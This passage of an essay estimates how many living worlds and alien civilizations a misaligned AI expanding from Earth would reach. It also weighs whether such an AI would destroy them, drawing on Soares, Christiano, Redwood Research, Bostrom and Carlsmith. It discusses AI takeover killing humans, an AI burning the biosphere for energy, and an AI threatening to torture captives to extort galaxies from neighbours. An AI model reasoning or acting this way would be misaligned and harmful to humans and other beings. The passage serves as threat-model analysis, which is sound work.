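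Early civilizations might also have claimed space without doing much in it yet. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization that mainly wanted to compute could wait for the universe to cool. An AI from Earth might then find that galaxies that looked empty already had owners. In that case, the models would greatly overestimate how much territory it could claim, and would also overestimate how much it could take from others.

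Civilizations may hardly ever expand. A reader's comment under *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Hanson's blog, attributes this view to the astronomer David Kipping and suggests a possible explanation, that one very early civilization might be quietly preventing expansion across a huge region. Such a civilization would presumably stop an AI from Earth too. But if civilizations rarely expand because they die out or lose interest, nothing would stop an AI that did expand, and most of the space it took would otherwise have stayed empty.

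### Whether anyone can test the assumptions

Cook's balanced estimate of the probability of being alone is 85% under self-sampling and less than 0.1% under self-indication, and telescopes cannot show which assumption is correct. Olson and Ord propose an indirect test. Self-indication strongly favours low speeds, and they treat this as a prediction about which technology will prove practical. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars, aims for 20% of the speed of light. If engineers showed that intergalactic travel at 90% of the speed of light was practical before astronomers had searched the sky thoroughly, that would count against self-indication.

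The test would not be decisive, because a thorough search that found nothing would make high speeds much less surprising. It would also come late, because anyone able to launch intergalactic probes would probably already have the technology an AI would use to expand. Decisions about preventing misalignment therefore have to be made while the number of rivals is still uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

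## How many living worlds the AI would reach first

In the model by Hanson and colleagues, each expanding civilization ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If an AI from Earth gets a territory of that size, the amount of life it finds there depends on how easily life starts and how far life usually develops.

Only one expanding civilization starts in each territory, so almost every planet must stop somewhere between having no life and producing an AI that leaves its star. If most of them stop after life has begun, the territory could be full of living worlds that never developed as far as Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter described this possibility in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Under his "hypothesis A-minus", simple life appears easily, but at least one later step is so hard that intelligence is very rare even where conditions are good. Nearly all the AI's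 victims beyond Earth would then be on worlds without civilizations.

### Counting the worlds in one territory

Hanson and colleagues count small galaxies as well as large ones, so their average galaxy has only about 100 million stars, roughly a thousandth as many as the Milky Way. A territory therefore has between 10 trillion and 3,000 trillion stars. A reasonable guess is one habitable planet for every ten stars, the middle of the range that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Their definition of a habitable planet requires little more than that it be rocky and at the right distance from its star.

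| Assumption | Smallest territory (100,000 galaxies) | Largest territory (30 million galaxies) | No rivals (20 billion galaxies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes on one habitable planet in 1,000 | 1 billion worlds | 300 billion worlds | 200 trillion worlds |
| Complex life on one planet per galaxy | 100,000 worlds | 30 million worlds | 20 billion worlds |

The last column applies if nobody else ever expands and the AI gets the whole reachable universe. It treats the galaxies in Ord's count as the same average size.

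If the average galaxy had one world with complex life, the Milky Way would have about 1,000. If the Milky Way has only one, and other galaxies have them in proportion to their stars, the AI would reach between 100 and 30,000 in its territory. The microbial count is just as sensitive to its assumed rate of one planet in 1,000, which is only an illustration.

### How many quiet civilizations would be alive

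Civilizations need a separate calculation because they may not last long. Suppose that 1,000 quiet civilizations arise for every expanding one. An average territory then has about 1,000 of them over its history, but they arise at different times. In one of the two scenarios for which Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures, the middle half of the starting dates for expanding civilizations covers about 2.5 billion years. If quiet civilizations start over the same period and last a million years each, the number alive at any moment is:

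1,000 × 1 million years ÷ 2.5 billion years ≈ 0.4

So the AI could take over millions of galaxies without meeting a living civilization before it reached its rivals. Even 0.4 is probably too high, because half of the civilizations start outside those 2.5 billion years. In the other scenario, the middle half of the civilizations start over a span of 6 billion years, which lowers the result to about 0.2.

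Nobody knows the ratio of quiet to expanding civilizations. Hanson and colleagues calculate how high it would have to be for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in various places. They again assume that each quiet civilization lasts a million years.

| Quiet civilizations per expanding one | What to expect at this ratio | Quiet civilizations alive at once in the AI's territory |
|---|---|---|
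| 1,000 | One somewhere whose light is reaching Earth now | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | One in the Milky Way at some time before now | 4 |
| 10 million | One in the Milky Way now | 4,000 |

These thresholds are for expansion at close to the speed of light. At half that speed, they are four to eight times lower, but they still imply that anyone who hopes to find a living civilization in the Milky Way should expect thousands of them in the AI's path.

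A high ratio also means very few civilizations expand. The median answer to a Twitter poll that one of the paper's authors ran about humanity's chances of expanding implied a ratio of only about 2.5. At that ratio, the AI would have about one chance in 1,000 of finding a quiet civilization alive anywhere in its territory. The self-indication assumption, however, favours high ratios.

If humanity is typical, its chance of producing an expanding civilization is one divided by the ratio. The expected number of quiet civilizations that an AI from Earth would reach, before assuming that it expands, is then:

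(1 ÷ ratio) × ratio × 1 million years ÷ 2.5 billion years = 0.0004

A universe with more quiet civilizations has more potential victims, but each civilization is less likely to release something that reaches the others, so these two effects cancel out. They don't cancel out for someone with good evidence that an AI from Earth would expand even though most civilizations don't.

Longer lifetimes raise the expected number of civilizations alive when the AI arrives. If quiet civilizations lasted a billion years, about 400 of the 1,000 in the original example would be alive then. These long-lived civilizations would be among the AI's main victims, but they might also be better able to defend themselves.

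### How easily life starts

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long civilizations remain detectable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that using a single best guess for each factor gives misleading answers.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this by multiplying together nine made-up factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 on average. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. But if each factor can fall anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make civilizations rare.

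The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues assume a median of one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies about a 50% chance that life starts on most habitable planets, and about a 40% chance that it is too rare for the AI's territory to contain any life that didn't come from Earth. That leaves about 10% for everything in between, such as life on one planet in 1,000. The AI would therefore probably find living worlds either almost everywhere or nowhere.

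Astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, which makes it more likely that none exist. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that humans are the only civilization in the observable universe at 39% to 85%, depending on which evidence they use. This evidence mostly lowers their estimate of how often life begins, because that is the factor they know least about.

This is weaker evidence against microbes being common than it seems. Sandberg and colleagues assume that at least one in 1,000 planets with life goes on to produce intelligence. They can assume this because they only count life that is able to evolve much further, and they treat the difficulty of getting that far as part of the origin of life. Microbes that never develop complex cells could therefore be common without making intelligent life any more common.

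#### Life's early start on Earth

Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, which suggests that it starts easily. But if intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, only planets where life started early would ever have anyone to notice. Kipping (2025) takes this into account in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. When the first evidence of life comes early enough, his formula for the minimum odds that life starts quickly rather than slowly is:

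odds ≥ *T* ÷ 2*t*

Here *T* is how long Earth supports life, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* is the time between Earth becoming habitable and the first evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of about 4 to 1. Carbon that may have come from living things 4.1 billion years ago gives about 9 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all known life to 4.2 billion years ago, which reduces *t* to about 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1.

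These odds would raise an undecided person's estimate that life starts quickly on planets like Earth from 50% to about 93%, but would raise an estimate of 1% only to about 12%. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) found that the answer depends mainly on starting assumptions, and that an early start is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. Kipping also warns that the 4.2-billion-year date may be wrong, and that conditions like early Earth's may themselves be rare. His result therefore supports the view that there are many microbial worlds, but does not establish it.

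### From microbes to civilizations

If microbes are common, the number of worlds with animals or civilizations depends on the later steps in evolution. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate how rare these steps are. They consider the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and assume that each step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. Complex cells, the kind that make up plants and animals, took more than a billion years to evolve from simpler ones.

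Earth's history can rule out very fast evolutionary steps but not very slow ones. If complex cells usually evolved within 100 million years, they would be unlikely to have taken over a billion years here. If they usually took a trillion years, humans could exist only on a rare planet where complex cells evolved much sooner, so Earth's history would look much the same. Assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a probability of more than 90% that fewer than one planet in a trillion completes all the steps.

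The result holds even if life itself starts easily. A version that allows life to have started almost immediately still gives a 46% chance that fewer than one planet in a trillion reaches complex cells. In that case, since the AI's territory has between one trillion and 300 trillion habitable planets by the count above, at most about 300 would have complex life, though an enormous number might have only microbes.

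Complex cells seem to be a greater obstacle than large bodies. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times on Earth, so a planet with complex cells probably has a good chance of developing something like seaweed. Intelligence is harder to judge. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

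#### An alternative without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether any of these steps was unlikely. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they point out that a step may look unique because its other occurrences left no trace. The ancestors of algae and plants gained the ability to photosynthesize by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had evolved and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second case.

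The first species to complete a step may also take over the available resources and keep others from repeating it. And evolution may have had to wait for Earth to change. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere permanently reached that threshold only about 400 million years ago, so Earth could not have supported humans for 91% of its history. If evolution had to wait for oxygen, humans could have evolved late even if they were not unlikely to evolve.

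Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of their model in which animals and intelligence had to wait for oxygen. This made those steps look faster, but the probability that intelligence arises on fewer than one planet in a trillion was still more than 60%. They argue that any alternative has to explain why several different steps each took so long. Mills and colleagues say they haven't disproved the hard steps, and that the rise of oxygen might itself be unlikely on other planets.

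If they are right, the AI could find far more civilizations. If one habitable planet in 1,000 is enough like Earth for evolution to produce a civilization, between one billion and 300 billion civilizations would arise in the AI's territory. If each lasted a million years, between 400,000 and 120 million would exist at the same time. These figures are rough, partly because the size of the territory comes from a model that assumes hard steps.

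They would also make the absence of expanding civilizations much harder to explain. At most one civilization in a billion could ever expand, and whatever stopped the others might stop an AI from Earth too.

### The search for life beyond Earth

As of December 2026, astronomers have not confirmed life anywhere beyond Earth. The best-known candidate outside the Solar System is K2-18b, a planet between Earth and Neptune in size that orbits in the habitable zone of a red dwarf, a small, dim star. In 2023, astronomers reported tentative signs there of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things such as marine algae.

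Later work has given the claim little support. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) reports that independent groups found the signal statistically insignificant and thought simple hydrocarbons might explain it. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) argues that the planet may have an ocean, but describes a reanalysis that confirmed methane and found no significant evidence of dimethyl sulfide.

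The data still offer some support for dimethyl sulfide. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (2026) compares five versions of the planet's spectrum from two earlier studies, and dimethyl sulfide is one of only three molecules that improve the fit by a factor of at least seven in all five. But the spectra from one of the studies are poor evidence for any particular molecule, because 19 pass that test, including octane, which is found in petrol, and limonene, which gives oranges their smell.

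Mars has produced a stronger candidate. In September 2025, NASA announced that the Perseverance rover had sampled a rock called Cheyava Falls, which has signs of ancient water, organic carbon and chemical reactions that could have fed microbes. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) calls this one of the strongest potential signs of life found on Mars, but not a detection of life. Gohd (2026) reports in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* that in June 2026 researchers announced hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust detections in the crater the rover is exploring. The material could have come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and Inyama (2026) writes in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples brought back to Earth can show which.

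### How a discovery would change the count

Discovering a second origin of life would change the estimates more than any new date for the origin of life on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that it would rule out the possibility that life is extraordinarily rare, which Earth's history alone can hardly do. It would also remove the 40% chance, in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate, that the AI's territory is almost lifeless. If one habitable planet in ten had life, the AI would reach between 100 billion and 30 trillion living worlds. Miller and Turchin's "trillions" would then be plausible even if rivals surrounded the AI.

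The second origin would have to be independent of life on Earth. Meteorites can carry rock between Mars and Earth, and Kipping considers the possibility that life started on Mars and came here. If Martian microbes were related to ours, we would learn that life can spread between neighbouring planets, but little about how often it starts. Life around another star would be much more likely to be independent, but also much harder to confirm from a distance.

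Finding an independent origin would also mean that whatever makes expanding civilizations rare probably comes after life begins. The obstacle could be the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence, in which case the AI would find many worlds with microbes but few with intelligent life. It could also be something that stops civilizations from expanding. Mills and colleagues explain that people who accept this reasoning would see ancient life on Mars as a bad sign for humanity's future. Finding an independent origin would also make an expanding AI from Earth somewhat less likely, but would raise the number of worlds we would expect it to threaten if it did expand.

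Telescopes could eventually show which steps are hard. Mills and colleagues predict that if life starts easily but rarely evolves oxygen-producing photosynthesis, astronomers will find many planets with atmospheres like early Earth's and few with oxygen. The AI's territory might then have billions of microbial worlds and no animals, so how much it matters if the AI harms them would depend almost entirely on the moral value of microbes. If oxygen is common on older planets, worlds with complex life could be common too, although complex cells might still be rare even on planets with enough oxygen for them.

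If Earth is the only living world, the AI has no other living world to destroy. If there is life elsewhere but humans are the only civilization, the AI has no rivals, and its territory is about 20 billion galaxies instead of the 30 million at most that it would have with rivals. It would then reach at least 600 times as many living worlds.

### Life that has not started yet

Worlds that are lifeless when the AI arrives might have had life later. The AI is responsible mainly for preventing life that would have started before neighbouring civilizations took the same worlds. If Hanson and colleagues are right, those civilizations would otherwise take the worlds near Earth in about 400 million to 4 billion years.

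If life starts quickly wherever it can, most suitable planets already have it, and the life the AI prevented would mainly be on planets that have not formed yet. Sandberg and colleagues use a range of star formation rates centred on ten new stars a year in the Milky Way. At that rate, the galaxy would add 4 billion to 40 billion stars to its existing 100 billion over 400 million to 4 billion years. If other galaxies add stars at a similar rate for their size, the number of worlds where the AI prevented life would be less than half the number of living worlds it reached.

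But the AI would also stop existing life from developing further. If a few of the microbial worlds it reached would have developed complex life before the neighbours came, the loss of that complex life could matter more than the loss of the microbes.

The AI could prevent life on far more worlds if it has no rivals and life starts slowly. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years. If a planet has the same tiny chance of producing life in any billion years, it is about 100 times as likely to produce life over a trillion years as in its first ten billion. An AI that arrived now would find few living worlds, but might prevent life from starting on 100 times as many. The difference would be much greater for complex life, which needs several unlikely steps.

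How many living worlds the AI would reach first depends on whether planets around red dwarfs can support life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that these planets suit complex life. If they were as suitable as Earth, their long lifetimes would make them between ten thousand and ten billion times as likely to produce intelligence, and it would be strange for humans to orbit a star like the Sun. The deadline that Hanson and colleagues propose would also explain why humans orbit such a star.

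On either explanation, an AI from Earth would prevent a much smaller amount of complex life than the long future of these stars suggests, either because the planets are unsuitable or because someone else would take them. We can't infer much about microbes from either explanation, and they might live around red dwarfs even if nothing more complex can.

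## Whether the AI would destroy the life it met, and whether humans would treat it better

The AI might leave alone some of the living worlds it reached. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) explains why he doesn't expect an AI that is completely indifferent to life to leave life on Earth alone. Most of his argument applies to any inhabited planet.

### Why indifference could be enough

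An indifferent AI has no reason to avoid harming life. Earth would lose its sunlight if the AI enclosed the Sun in collectors or took it apart, and the biosphere stores energy that the AI could use. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight gives in a day. The biosphere's energy is very little compared with the Sun's output, but the AI can use both, and it gains from burning the biosphere as long as it gets more energy out than it puts in.

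Extra energy would let the AI start expanding sooner and so reach more galaxies. Soares adds that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

Collectors around an alien star would also leave a living planet in the dark. The planet might not freeze, because collectors orbiting inside its orbit would give off most of the energy they collected as heat.

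The argument from speed is much weaker for inhabited systems beyond our own. On Earth, anything that slows the AI down delays its whole expansion, though by Ord's figures a month's delay would put only about a quarter of one galaxy out of reach. By the time its probes reach another inhabited system, the AI has other stars to build from, so sparing that system would lose it only what the system could provide. The AI could also come back later, because gravity holds the stars of a galaxy together while other galaxies recede, so a living world that it passed over for a million years would not be permanently safe.

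The worry about rivals applies mainly to civilizations that have computers or might soon build them. One commenter on Soares's post thinks even these would take few resources to control, because several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

### What it would cost to spare a living system

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, wanted the argument put in numbers. He guessed that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by sparing humans, mostly because of the delay. If the loss were that small, even a very weak preference about whether humans lived or died would matter more than the resources. He thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people was closer to 50% than to 99%.

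For an alien system, the cost is mainly the share of resources the AI gives up. If it leaves one star alone in a galaxy of 100 billion, it gives up:

1 ÷ 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxy's stars

It could give up far less by using the star and letting through only the light that falls on the living planet. Yudkowsky calculates in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The total cost depends on how common life is:

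| How common living planets are | Cost of leaving each living system alone | Cost of leaving only the planet's light |
|---|---|---|
| One in the galaxy | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ |
| One for every 10,000 stars | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22 trillion |
| One for every 10 stars | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 billion |

The last column assumes that every star and planet is like the Sun and Earth. It also leaves out the work of pointing the swarm's waste heat away from the planet and keeping the gap in the right place as the planet moved. If the swarm radiated its waste heat evenly, a planet outside it would receive about as much heat from the swarm as from its star, so letting the starlight through would roughly double its heating. Sparing the planet would still take few resources, but the AI would have to do it deliberately.

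Yudkowsky accepts that survival would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, but denies that this makes it likely. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send someone $77, but he would need a reason, and he does not send it to everyone who would like it. The large gap between the two cost columns matters only if the AI has some reason to spare life, since a weak reason might be enough to protect a planet's light but not the rest of its system.

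### Reasons the AI might have to leave life alone

#### Caring a little

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. The estimate falls to about 70% after allowing for cases where a small motive is not enough, such as when the AI is too impatient to accept any delay or never gets around to something so unimportant to it. A commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, reasoning that training good enough to make an AI really care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

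None of these estimates applies directly to aliens. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for serving humans, so any attachment they keep is probably to humans. Training could also leave them with a more general attitude. One commenter on Soares's post expects an AI shaped by human culture to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, and to do so just as readily for "octopus people". That attitude would protect alien civilizations and perhaps animals, but it would protect microbes only if the AI thought they mattered too.

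Even an AI that always wants more stars could care enough about aliens to spare them. The commenter who doubted Redwood Research's estimate imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If the same penalty applied to aliens, killing ten billion of them would lose the AI as many points as it would gain from ten million stars, so it would leave their planet alone. It would lose no points for destroying a planet of microbes. The commenter gave only about a 1% chance that training would produce preferences like these.

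An AI could also care about a civilization without preserving its world. Redwood Research points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or keep only digital copies of them. Soares worries that an AI that liked something about humans would replace them with a version it liked better. Either kind of care would put alien forests and reefs at risk.

#### Study and trade

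Living worlds contain information that an AI could not easily work out, such as how evolution proceeds from different chemistry. The AI could therefore spare the first few living worlds it found in order to study them. But if it found a billion worlds with similar microbes, it could study a few thousand and use the rest. It could also record a world in detail before destroying it. A civilization might stay interesting for longer because it keeps producing new information.

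Civilizations could also offer to trade. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky argues that the law does not guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight it uses. Horses were useful to humans for thousands of years, but after cars arrived, many were no longer worth their feed. Soares expects an AI to trade with humans only until it can turn their matter into a better trading partner.

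A third party might pay instead. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. An AI from Earth could do the same with the species it found as it expanded, including microbes if a buyer wanted them. But the buyer would have to prefer those particular species to new life it could create with the same resources. Some buyers might be satisfied with a stored record, and then the living world would not survive.

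#### Fear of someone stronger

An AI leaving Earth would not know who else was out there. If an older civilization punished newcomers for destroying life, sparing it would be worthwhile whenever:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is the share of its resources the AI would lose if punished, and *c* is the share it would give up to spare life. Suppose one star in 10,000 has a living planet, the AI gives up only the starlight that falls on each living planet, and punishment would take 1% of the AI's resources. Sparing life is worthwhile for the AI if the chance of punishment is above one in 220 billion. If the AI had to leave each living planet's whole system alone, the chance would have to be above 1%.

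Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a more general reason to expect such rules. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running a simulation that humans live in. They may have developed norms, as countries have, and could influence places they don't control by treating newcomers based on how they expect the newcomers to behave. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what the norms were. It would follow them whatever its goals if it had selfish reasons to, but it would need moral motives if the only reasons were moral.

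Nobody knows whether these norms would protect the life in the AI's path. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote for each civilization and one vote for each joule of available energy. If votes were based on energy, a civilization on a single planet would have almost no influence. Microbes would have no vote under either rule, so they would be protected only if a member of the host cared about them.

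Bostrom also considers a host made up mostly of AIs from failed attempts at alignment. If those failures usually produced the same goal, the host might welcome another AI that shared it, even one that wanted unlimited resources.

The very low threshold in the calculation is weak evidence that the AI would spare life. An AI that could not rule out punishment for destroying life would also have to consider punishment for sparing it, perhaps by an older power that wanted no new rivals to evolve. Fear would make the AI spare life only if it had some evidence that destroying life was more likely to be punished. Signs that an older civilization had protected living worlds elsewhere would be such evidence, but humans have found none so far.

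#### Expanding quietly, or wanting less

Some writers think advanced machines would not use up whole galaxies. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects machine industry to spread between stars in a way that is hard to see. In his example, a civilization sends 10-kilogram probes at 1% of light speed to the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each success leads to two or three more launches, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. The outposts use little power, and they can work on airless bodies and observe living worlds without landing. Even a billion of them would occupy only about 1% of the Milky Way's stars.

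This kind of expansion would be nearly harmless, but it follows from the goals of Ivliev's civilizations, which send out probes to back up their life and knowledge, study other planets, and survive disasters at home. He calls rationality "goal-relative", and it would not be rational for an AI that wanted as much computing power as possible to leave most of a star's light unused. Ivliev also rejects explanations for why we see no aliens that require every advanced civilization to stay at home, because one exception could fill a large region. For the same reason, aliens could not rely on every expanding AI being quiet.

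Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests there may be no incentive to colonize entire galaxies. He defines returns as diminishing if they grow more slowly than any root of the resources used. The usual example is logarithmic growth, which is roughly how people's life satisfaction rises with income. He also argues that wealth makes cooperation easier, because the rich lose little by sharing.

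An AI with logarithmic returns to resources would still have reason to expand. Every doubling would be worth the same to it, so going from half a galaxy to a whole one would be worth as much as going from one star to two. Expansion would therefore still be worthwhile if self-copying probes took few resources to build. But a small incentive would be enough to make such an AI leave some of the galaxy alone. Having 100 billion stars instead of one would be worth about 25 units to it, and it would lose only 0.0001 units by giving up one star in 10,000.

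Vallstrom's argument for cooperation works best between parties that can help each other later. One of his examples is a hunter who shares food after a lucky day and receives some after an unlucky one. A quiet civilization might have little to give a superintelligence in return, and microbes have nothing to give.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's wants would stay limited. If it had a hundred goals and more energy always helped with even one of them, it would have reason enough to enclose the star.

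The reasons differ in whom they protect, and in whether they would still work for an AI whose goals reward every extra unit of matter:

| Reason to spare life | Microbes | Civilizations | If every extra unit of matter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cares a little about other beings | Only if it thinks microbes matter | Yes, though perhaps not their planet | Works only if its goals also give those beings weight |
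| Life is worth studying | A sample | Yes, for longer | Works while the knowledge brings in more than the system would |
| Someone will trade for it | Only if a buyer wants microbes | Yes, until the AI has a better use for their matter | Works while the trade brings in more than the system would |
| Someone stronger might punish the AI | Only if that someone values microbes | Perhaps | Works, because punishment would cost matter |
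| The AI needs only a few quiet outposts | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Extra resources are worth less and less | Only together with another reason | Only together with another reason | Fails |

### Conflict with other expanding civilizations

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could still cause outcomes worse than death if it could gain by making threats. Redwood Research thinks an AI is unlikely to want to harm humans in particular, but it mentions threats as one possible motive and thinks they could lead to such outcomes.

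If the AI's territory eventually bordered that of a compassionate civilization, the AI could threaten to torture captured aliens, or minds it had created for the purpose, unless its neighbour gave up some galaxies. It would not need to be cruel to try this, only to want the galaxies. The threat works because the neighbour cares about the captives, so they would be in more danger near a compassionate civilization than near an indifferent one. Microbes would be of little use as hostages unless the neighbour valued them.

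The AI would have no reason to carry out the threat if the neighbour gave in, or if the AI knew that the neighbour never would. The danger is that the neighbour might refuse because it wrongly thought the AI was bluffing, and the AI might then go ahead so that others would believe it next time. If the two were millions of light years apart, each answer would take millions of years to arrive, so both might have to commit to a response before learning what the other had decided. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Cook's model, works on how to prevent conflicts like this between AIs. Bostrom suggests that even civilizations at war might welcome a common norm, or an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

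Ordinary war seems less likely. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an article in which Torres predicted that humans who spread through space would split into many species in constant fear of one another. Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage between stars. They could see an attack coming and gather their forces near home, while attackers would have to bring everything with them. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Attackers who wanted resources could also usually find undefended stars elsewhere.

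He makes an exception for a huge difference in technology, which he thinks is possible between aliens and humanity's descendants. An AI that reached a quiet civilization would have that kind of advantage. His argument therefore applies to expanding civilizations but not to weaker ones. The undefended stars would also run out if Hanson and colleagues are right that expanding civilizations eventually fill all of space, although defenders would still have an advantage.

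A race for resources could do harm without any fighting. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover is a conflict between several AIs, since one that moved a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of everything. Two civilizations approaching the same empty galaxies would have a similar reason to hurry. But their probes could fly straight to each galaxy and build at lifeless stars, so sparing the inhabited ones need not slow them down. The race would mainly endanger inhabited star systems that were the best places to build.

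### What a human-guided expansion would do instead

If humans kept control of their AI, they might also spread through space, and they would meet the same living worlds. Preventing misalignment protects aliens only to the extent that humans would treat them better:

harm due to misalignment = harm by the AI − harm by a human-guided expansion

If the AI would ruin 90% of the living worlds it reached and humans would ruin 80%, misalignment accounts for the loss of only 10% of those worlds. If humans would ruin 10%, misalignment accounts for the loss of 80%.

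#### Planetary protection

Humans already have rules about alien life. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination when they explore other worlds. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes guidelines on how clean a spacecraft must be before it visits a place where life might exist. NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017 so that neither could crash into a moon whose ocean might be habitable.

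One encouraging sign is that humans already spend more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting microbes that may not exist. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and cleaning a single spacecraft costs far more than that. If one star in 10,000 has a living planet, an AI that spent the same share of its resources on those planets could leave each of them the light from its star.

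But the guidelines mainly exist to protect science. Microbes from Earth could ruin the search for life on Mars by making it impossible to tell what was there before. Protecting science gives no reason to leave Martian microbes alone once scientists have finished studying them. Nobody has yet had to give up a valuable planet or star for the sake of the life there, so the guidelines are weak evidence of what humans would do if they could use such a planet or star.

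The online post *on eating the sun* predicts that humans will eventually dismantle the Sun even if they stay in power. A commenter disagrees, arguing that under any even vaguely democratic system, most people would probably want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. This is a plausible reason to expect people to keep the Sun, but it wouldn't protect an alien star, because the aliens living near it would have no vote.

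#### Being nicer than a paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how humans should differ from "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. He argues that better goals are not enough. A strict utilitarian with unlimited power would also have a reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into happiness. An AI perfectly aligned with such a person could destroy alien worlds as thoroughly as Clippy would.

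Carlsmith thinks humans should differ from a misaligned AI by being nice, which means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Fridman is trapped inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. A nice person would not slaughter them all to escape, even if that were easy. If the aliens were peaceful and devoted everything they had to paperclips, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, although he would find their way of life pointless. Carlsmith wants humans to help others on the others' own terms when doing so takes little sacrifice.

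Even nice humans might interfere with alien life. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. The humans decide to stop them by force, while looking for ways to preserve their culture. Soares mentions that people who set out to preserve nature on Earth might change it to reduce animal suffering, and humans might do the same to an alien biosphere. Whether this would count as harm depends on what makes a biosphere valuable.

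Niceness responds to what others want, so it protects civilizations best. Carlsmith is open to extending it to beings that are not conscious, and tentatively suggests that their ability to think and act for themselves is what matters. He leaves open whether wild animals have a right to their territory. This kind of respect would give microbes little or no protection. A planet where life has not yet begun has nobody on it to respect, so nice humans might use its star without hesitation.

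Humans might also take galaxies that aliens would have used later. Carlsmith says distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, but he compares competing for them to two countries racing to settle empty land, and he distinguishes this sharply from invading someone. An expansion that followed his advice could therefore cause far less destruction than a misaligned AI would, but almost as much prevention and displacement.

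#### How likely humans are to follow this advice

Humans have often treated weaker groups badly when they wanted their land. Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas as a case where trade failed to protect the weak. Ćirković is more hopeful. He thinks aggression and favouritism toward kin come from natural selection, and that minds no longer shaped by it would lose them. But even a peaceful civilization would ruin living planets if it enclosed every star it reached.

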